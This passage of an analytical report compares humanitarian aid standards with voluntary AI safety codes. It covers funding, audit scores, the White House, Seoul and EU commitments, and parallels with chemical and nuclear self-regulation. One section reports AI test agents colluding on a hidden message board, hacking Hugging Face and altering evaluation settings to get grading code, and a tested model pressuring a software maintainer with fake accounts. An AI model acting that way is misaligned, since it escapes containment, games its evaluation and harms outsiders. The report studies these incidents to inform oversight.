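| Including older and disabled people | 2018 | Nobody | Two people at charities, as volunteers |
| Camp management | 2021 | A working group of the agencies that coordinate camps | Two people, on top of their normal jobs |
| Crops | 2022 | A project steering group at an American university | No active secretariat since the launch grant ended |

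Stork had led camp management work at the Danish Refugee Council, which helps run the camp standards, and his interviews were all about bodies with an interest in more funding. This is a reason to be cautious about his recommendations, but it gives less reason to doubt his account of who runs what.

The economic recovery standards cover work such as cash transfers and support for small businesses. The SEEP Network, an alliance of NGOs, developed and hosted them. Stork writes in one place that SEEP closed and in another that it withdrew as host in 2018. Sphere has since kept the handbook online but has no money to promote or revise it, so the advice will slowly go out of date. Stork describes the standards as in "abeyance".

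### Who pays

Sphere is one of the most secure of the seven, but it is tiny. It had the equivalent of 6.2 full-time staff in early 2023. By the end of 2024, after two departures, it listed five staff of its own in Switzerland and a few on loan from partners. Its income was CHF 1.03 million in 2024, almost the same as in 2023.

| Sphere's income, 2024 | Swiss francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two US government agencies | 585,180 | 57% |
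| Swiss foreign ministry | 200,000 | 19% |
| Membership fees | 167,550 | 16% |
| Handbook sales | 2,450 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 78,560 | 8% |

Without the American grants, the rest of this income would have covered less than 60% of Sphere's staff costs. At the end of the year, Sphere had CHF 314,850 in reserves, enough for about three and a half months of spending.

Sphere had already lost funding from two donors in quick succession. Germany provided almost a third of Sphere's main grants in 2021 and nothing in 2023, and Denmark's funding ended in 2022. Britain's DEC filled part of the gap, but only for work related to the war in Ukraine.

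Even a small office has to respond when others misuse the standards. In 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which had American and Israeli backing, told the UN Secretary-General in a letter that its food deliveries followed the Sphere Handbook. Sphere published a reaction, according to its *2025 Q2 roundup* (2025). It could do little more, because anyone may use the Handbook and nobody checks how they use it.

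### The cuts of 2025

Humanitarian funding worldwide fell by 10% in 2024, according to *Humanitarian year in review* (2026). In January 2025 the US government ordered a stop to work on aid projects it was funding, and later cancelled much of the money. American humanitarian funding fell from $11 billion to $2.5 billion, according to INTERSOS's *2025 Annual Report*. The UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, responded with the "humanitarian reset", a drive to concentrate on the most urgent needs and cut duplication.

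Both developments threatened the standards bodies. Five of the seven in Stork's study had at some point relied on American grants. Stork found that the stop-work orders had hit them hard, and many interviewees had to answer his funding questions separately for the periods before and after the orders. The reset also put pressure on a field with nine separate handbooks. Sphere had warned in its mid-term review that donors might force standards bodies to merge before anyone had studied whether merging would work.

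By mid-2025 Sphere was sharing its office, IT support, and finance and operations support with the CHS Alliance. A German partner was lending it a staff member for a year, and its new head of fundraising came through a Swiss placement scheme for job-seekers. Sphere promised in *Humanitarian Standards Save Lives*, a brochure for supporters, that work on the next Handbook would start in 2025. Its director wants that edition to be more digital and easier to update. Small, regular updates might be easier to fund than one large project every seven to ten years, but translators and trainers would have to keep up with a text that kept changing.

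The CHS Alliance lost less. Its income in 2025 was CHF 2.23 million, slightly more than it spent, and it listed no American agency among its donors for the year. But it had to stop a new programme, CHS LOCALED, within weeks of launching it, because USAID had been paying for it. The programme would have built a network of assessors from member organisations to help others meet the standard. Members in several countries have since begun forming groups to learn from one another, but the Alliance was still looking for money for the joint assessments. American cuts also threatened its training for people who investigate sexual abuse, and a partner, Humentum, took over the online part.

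Audits continued, with HQAI lowering its prices from 2025 and switching to the revised CHS on schedule. The number of organisations that had completed some form of verification also rose during the year, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the cuts because the total would still include any that stopped paying for audits. The Alliance ended 2025 with more members than ever, so demand for the standard held up. National and local NGOs now make up 60% of its members, and few of them could pay enough in fees to replace a large government grant.

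### Many users, few payers

Stork calls standards a global public good, and Sphere's Handbook is free, so Sphere cannot rely on readers for income. Membership fees are not a promising substitute. Sphere lowered them in 2021 to attract and keep members, and its review recommended moving away from them because NGOs are tired of paying fees to many networks.

Donors benefit from the standards too, and some pay nothing towards their upkeep. Luxembourg and the European Commission rely on CHS audits, but neither was on the Alliance's list of donors for 2025. The lack of evidence about results makes it harder to ask donors for money. Sphere had promised an impact study by 2025. In the second quarter of that year, three students in Geneva completed a report on how Sphere could evaluate its work.

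Stork wants donors that require a standard to help pay for it, through multi-year grants and a pooled fund that would give every standards body a basic income. Agencies could also include the cost of Sphere training in their project budgets, as they do for other necessities. He suggests spreading the work among several organisations, as the child protection group does, so that a standard does not depend on one or two enthusiasts. He also thinks the standards bodies should consider sharing governance.

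Stork's most practical proposal, which would cost almost nothing, is that every standards body publish a charter setting out who makes decisions and how revisions happen. The charter would include a "business continuity" clause naming who takes over if the money runs out or the host closes. Few bodies had planned for this. Such a clause would keep a standard available and make clear who had the right to change it, but it would not pay for a revision. The economic recovery standards already have a caretaker and are still going out of date. Stork names Sphere as a possible fallback for other standards, but Sphere itself got more than half its income from the US government in 2024.

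## What do AI codes require, and have companies kept to them?

Aid agencies wrote most of their codes themselves, but governments brokered the main codes for AI companies. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) in July 2025. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Signing is voluntary in every case, but EU law backs the Code of Practice.

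| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies, the last of them Apple in 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones | Most large Western developers; Meta refused, and xAI signed one chapter of three | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX |
| What it requires | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Risk assessment, security measures and reports to the regulator | Internal safety team, technical controls, outside audit, board review |
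| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | The European Commission's AI Office | Auditors whom each company hires, then its own board |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | Nothing | Orders and fines under the EU's AI Act | Nothing formal |

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments, in 2023. Eight more joined that September. When Apple signed the following July, the White House called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

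The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities, and to have outsiders do the same. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, and reward people who reported faults. They would guard their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. They would also mark AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. These promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

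The wording left large gaps. The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it did not apply to the products the companies were already selling. For the companies that signed in September, it covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that some signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for them. They also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

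The Seoul commitments are narrower and more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model becomes intolerable, and explain how the company will stay below them. A company that cannot do this has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. But each company sets its own thresholds, as if every aid agency chose its own minimum ration. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the Seoul summit, did not set up a body to check the frameworks or rule on breaches.

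The EU Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs it must assess four risks in particular: that a model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, that it helps someone attack computer systems, that it manipulates people on a large scale, and that humans lose control of it. The company must send the AI Office a report on each such model and normally has to bring in independent evaluators. If one of its models is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must tell the AI Office within five days.

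The underlying duties come from the EU's AI Act, which binds every company that offers such models in the EU. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets them. In July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way. The duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026).

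The newest code is also the shortest, a one-page pact that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as having "four layers of controls and auditing" and a vague reference to future laws or regulations. President Trump called it "morally binding". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Microsoft and Amazon, which were in the first group in 2023, are not among the six signatories.

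The accord had no dates until early December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies are also to hire them a month before the standards are due, and because the standards are internal, each company will presumably be audited against rules it wrote itself.

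Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to, and said its purpose was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has argued for slowing the development of the most powerful models, also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to think the job was done, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

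Wang and colleagues also make a more general case for voluntary codes before criticising them. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, aim at something other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. But a company can sign a code and change nothing, and its signature may still persuade the public that it has acted.

### How 16 companies scored

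Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 indicators, each copied from the original text, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. Where the text was vague, they wrote their own criteria. To meet the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

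The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53.3%.

| Company | First signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% |
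| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.3% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% |

(Wang and colleagues print 36.7% for Adobe, but their averages add up only if it scored 50%.)

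Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best score was 66.7%. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, which cannot be right, because it would be only 21% even if the other five companies had all scored 66.7%. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights, so a company that published nothing scored zero whatever it had done. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret from thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure is possible. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the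 eight companies that scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report faults, because a reward for reporting faults works only if people know about it.

Some scores are too generous for the same kind of reason. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-made sound and images, but half of them got full marks because they had no models that make either. Without those points, the overall average would be about 50%. All 16 companies met the indicator on reporting what their models can do, which they also do to sell them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

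The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their first decisions. Two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time, so this is respectable, but the scores still depended a good deal on judgement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

It is much harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, scored 74.4% on average, and the other ten companies 40.7%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined two months later 44.6%. Every company in both groups had more than 15 months to publish its documents, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the early signatories' business better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study shows how they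 stood at the end of 2024 but not whether they had improved. The early studies of Sphere had the same gap. The scores are even weaker evidence of whether anyone was safer.

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* had earlier reached similar conclusions. On the first anniversary of the commitments, she asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming, marking AI-made content and safety research, but less on sharing information and on reporting by either the companies or outsiders.

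### The evidence on Seoul and the EU Code

The Seoul commitments set a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025, which makes their effect easier to see. By the end of 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one before the Seoul summit, so signing cannot explain those three. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the month of the deadline, and xAI published a draft. That timing is unlikely to be chance, so the deadline probably led companies to publish. The other eight signatories still had no published framework at the end of 2025.

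The twelve frameworks themselves leave out a lot. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, or to say which capabilities would make them pause development. The second omission concerns something close to the core of what they had promised in Seoul. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, though, so a low score does not prove a breach.

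A dispute over Google shows how hard it is to establish a breach. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold some information and set no timetable for publishing test results for a particular model. There was also nobody to decide who was right.

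Under the EU Code, somebody decides whether companies have complied, but the public sees less of the evidence. Companies send their full model reports to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where it helps to assess or reduce a risk. A study like the one by Wang and colleagues would therefore miss most of what companies do under the Code. Outsiders will have to judge the Code mainly by what the Commission does with the reports.

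### Who checks the companies from inside

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the codes required by giving outside assessors access from inside the companies. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the most capable AI models, much the same access as its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people got company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious people and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the information and give the public their conclusions.

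OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR is again one of them. The others are Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessors | Anthropic | OpenAI |
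| Assessors | METR, with the widest access; SecureBio and Accenture, with less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who publishes the findings | METR; the others have more limited rights | The assessors |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that the company has no veto over what the assessors publish. This matters, and an aid agency that fails an audit can't suppress the public summary either. But HQAI scores every agency against the same requirements, while the AI assessors have no common text, and each agrees its scope with the company it is examining.

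METR's earlier work for Anthropic gives an example of redaction in practice. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"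 would have been more informative than "less than two". The public learned how close the estimate was to two only because METR had read the private version. Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict but not the evidence for it, so readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

People disagree about whether METR deserves that trust. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The claim that it is too close rests partly on METR's own admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

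SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, and METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staffing. The point about authority still stands, because no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to let anyone in. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

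Companies reasonably worry that every outsider who holds their secrets is one more target for thieves. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, said that evaluators need skill and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face, which already had its own experience of an AI company's safety testing, was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator too.

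### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

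OpenAI had the highest score in the study of the 2023 commitments, much as Oxfam had been among the most active supporters of humanitarian standards before the scandal over its staff in Haiti. The score describes the company 18 months before the break-in, and one case does not show that it is worthless. Even a perfect score would not have helped much, because none of the 30 indicators covers whether a company can contain a model while testing it. The 2023 commitments include testing what models can do in cyberspace, which OpenAI was doing when its agents got out.

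Better information inside the company might not have helped either. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some staff already knew what an auditor would have been hired to find. An assessor who can talk to those employees and publish what they say could make such warnings harder to ignore. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors about four months after the break-in, so the agreements have not been tested in a case like this.

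In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because this happened during an outside body's own test, more outside testing will not reduce this kind of risk unless the testers can also contain the models.

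On 28 July, METR published a note on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, including which questions they should answer and what access they might need. None of the codes Americans had brokered by then gave anyone a right to that access. The accord followed two months later. Basu described it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

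Europe has more power to respond, if the law covers what happened. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on the 4th. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

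There are two obstacles to a fine. The break-in happened before the power to fine began on 2 August, so a fine may have to be based on something the companies did or failed to do later. The AI Act also exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers tests on unreleased models, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the only one of the four codes backed by fines would not cover the activity that led to the break-in.

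On 16 November, California became the first government to sue OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state did not need a code to sue, but its lawyers may find the codes useful as evidence, since OpenAI had publicly promised since 2023 to test for this kind of danger.

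## How far does the AI industry resemble the aid sector?

Aid agencies' experience is a useful guide to AI codes only if the conditions that made humanitarian codes work or fail also hold for AI companies. Some of them do, but the main differences make an AI code easier to agree on and harder to keep.

### Money and the power to insist

Donors pay for the aid that refugees receive, so a donor can withhold its money until an auditor has examined the agency, as Luxembourg's foreign ministry does. AI companies earn much of their money from the people and firms that use their products, so the pressure has to come from customers. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, write that market forces drive the adoption of private technical standards more than government orders do, and they think this is a promising basis for governing AI. Customers will certainly demand a model that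 does not leak their data, but they have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and no customer was in a position to object.

Investors may push AI companies towards risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of how insurers might make those companies more careful, points out that venture capital rewards risky bets and very fast growth. Insurers could one day play the role that donors play in aid. Major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance. A developer that needed cover would then have to satisfy the insurers that still offered it.

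Aid workers most often gave lack of money as their reason for missing Sphere's standards, which would be a poor excuse for a leading AI company. If costs keep rising, only the richest companies and states will be able to train the most advanced models, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Even the AI industry's outside testers are rich by humanitarian standards. In six months of 2026, METR raised commitments worth more than fifty times Sphere's income for all of 2024.

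But a large budget doesn't guarantee that a company will spend enough on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research linking low operating margins to less safe products and more injuries at work. It also describes an economic model by Evans and Gilpatric, in which a firm's level of care depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. A firm most at risk from an accident may spend more on safety than it should, while one most at risk from poor profits spends too little. An AI start-up racing to find customers is probably in the second group. Even a company with enough money can run short of time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety information, and nobody has suggested that a lack of money caused the delay.

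### Rivals, and how many have to agree

Aid agencies compete for grants, but an agency that meets the CHS seldom loses anything to one that does not. The main costs of meeting it are an audit and staff time. An AI company that holds back a model to keep its Seoul promise may lose customers to a rival that releases one. The same legal study calls this a free-rider problem, because a careless developer keeps all the savings but could turn the public against the whole industry.

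A voluntary code should be easier to agree in AI than in aid because fewer organisations are involved. By 2000 the networks behind Sphere represented almost 1,500 agencies, whereas six companies signed the White House accord. According to Lawfare, every major AI developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, although membership is voluntary and the Forum has no legal powers.

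A developer that stays out of an AI code can also do more damage than an agency that ignores an aid code. An unqualified agency that flew into Haiti could harm the people it treated, but a reckless AI developer could harm people anywhere. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe a related danger, the "unilateralist's curse": when several well-meaning groups decide separately whether to do something risky, the chance that at least one misjudges the danger rises with the number of groups. An aid code does some good even if half the sector ignores it, but a single company could defeat a code against releasing a dangerous model. All six signatories of the accord are American, so it leaves out developers in every other country.

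### Whether anyone knows what good practice is

Doctors knew how to treat cholera long before Goma, and much of Sphere's work was collecting what specialists already knew. People's need for water also changes very little, and the 15 litres a day in the 1998 trial edition is still in the 2018 Handbook.

AI developers have much less to collect. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, notes that companies often test for dangerous abilities they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a model is safe. A test may find nothing because it is badly designed. ITU also wants formal standards to be written much faster, but Mueller and Yoo point out that the detailed specifications that give developers the clearest guidance also go out of date the soonest. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than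 any then on the market, a threshold the leading companies passed long ago. An AI code full of numbers would need new editions far more often than Sphere, which publishes one about every seven years.

### What people at risk can do

An AI company's customers can cancel a subscription, whereas the refugees in the Tanzanian camps could not move about freely or choose another agency. People who never signed up don't have that choice, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. But these outsiders are still better placed than refugees. Hugging Face is a company with lawyers, and California sued OpenAI within four months of the break-in, while in the aid sector the CHS Alliance processed eight complaints in all of 2025.

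Legal penalties are also more readily available against AI companies in Europe than they were against aid agencies. England's charity regulator finally punished Oxfam eight years after the events in Haiti, whereas European officials can already fine an AI company under the law behind the EU Code. The American accord has no such law behind it, so in this respect it is more like humanitarian aid.

### Responsible Care

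In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a compulsory code for its members, called Responsible Care. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, as AI companies do under the Seoul commitments. Members assessed themselves once a year and the chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", never expelled anyone for falling short.

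The evidence here is much better than any on Sphere, because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, so it could compare members with non-members and had three years of data from before the scheme. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Companies that joined had been dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members. In one statistical model, members improved more slowly, but the difference disappeared in a stricter model that compared each company with itself over time.

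Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in that decade, so any member could have credited the code for its own falling emissions. Nobody could have tested that claim without comparing members with non-members. HQAI's rising audit scores might likewise reflect improvements that would have happened without the standard.

Later research made Responsible Care look worse on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They corrected for companies choosing whether to join by using influences on that choice that should not directly affect a plant's pollution. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more than comparable non-members' plants, enough to offset about four years of the industry's usual progress in cutting emissions.

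As a remedy, the association made outside checks compulsory from 2005. Members had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years, the same term as a CHS certificate. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors certified management practices, which also make up most of what a CHS auditor scores. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they give reason not to assume that better audit scores mean better results for people.

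The scheme did better on accidents in its early years. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69.3% between 1988 and 2001. A different method produced an estimate less than a quarter as large, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, suggest that safety rules are in every plant's own interest. An explosion can wreck the owner's factory and kill its workers, while most pollution harms people outside the plant. If this explains why the scheme did better on accidents, an AI company will probably keep its promise to protect its model weights from theft more faithfully than its promises to protect outsiders.

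Responsible Care seems to have helped the industry's reputation regardless. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the scheme began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. King and Lenox had seen the danger that a trade association can protect its members' shared reputation by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. When campaigners called 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public, only about 19 plants answered all nine.

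### The nuclear inspectors

The March 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, frightened the owners of every other American reactor. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. They had a financial reason to watch each other from 1975, when Congress made all of them share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, but they set up no effective way of doing so until after Three Mile Island.

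*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the institute had no legal authority over the utilities and relied on peer pressure. Its teams evaluated each plant about every 17 months and kept the reports from the public. Inspectors from the federal regulator, the NRC, could read the reports but not keep copies, and they continued to do their own inspections.

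INPO got more out of peer pressure than aid agencies have. During its first 15 years it persuaded companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular faults, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A plant's score affects what it pays the industry's own insurer, which accepts only INPO members. If a company still won't listen, INPO can also go to the regulator. It once leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the regulator, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

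The results look good. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that reactors had been running about 60% of the time and later ran more than 90%. The United States has had no comparable accident since. But the government was also tightening its rules in those years, and every utility joined, so there were no non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their pollution study, that this makes codes in concentrated industries hard to evaluate. AI codes will have the same problem when all the leading companies sign on the same day.

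| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 of about 1,500 chemical companies in 1990 | Every utility with a nuclear plant |
| Who checked | The company itself, with some peer review from 1996 | INPO's teams, at every plant |
| What a poor performer risked | Gentle pressure | Higher insurance costs, pressure from other chief executives, exposure to the regulator |
| Results | Pollution no better than at other plants, or worse; probably fewer accidents | Reactors ran much more of the time; no comparison group |

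### Why the nuclear scheme was stronger

King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's study of INPO, name three differences: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a federal commission with power over their licences backed the scheme. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) gives a slightly different list: peer pressure, public trust that any one company could destroy for all of them, and a permanent threat of regulation. According to Claims Journal, people inside the industry credited chief executives and private peer review, not penalties. The two explanations are compatible, because criticism from peers is harder to ignore when those peers can call the regulator.

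The AI industry resembles nuclear power in having few companies and a fragile shared reputation, but its companies compete much more like those in the chemical industry. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a specialist from Exelon, a large nuclear utility, once spent a week helping the staff of a competitor's reactor, with his managers' support. It is hard to picture OpenAI doing the same for Anthropic. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered copying INPO for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists the obstacles: oil had many more companies than the 26 nuclear utilities, more varied technology, and executives worried about trade secrets. AI has fewer companies than oil, but its technology is also varied and its developers also worry about trade secrets.

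The nuclear industry is providing a small test of whether voluntary standards carry over to young technology companies. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs have founded several companies to build new kinds of reactor. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that, of the nine in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the companies said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the government would oversee small reactors. A former official at the regulator said newcomers question anything that does not add directly to their profits. INPO was in talks with a dozen other companies, and most of the newcomers are years from generating power, so more may join. For now, a voluntary scheme that every established utility accepts has little influence on young companies competing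 to build new reactors.

### Where the comparison fails

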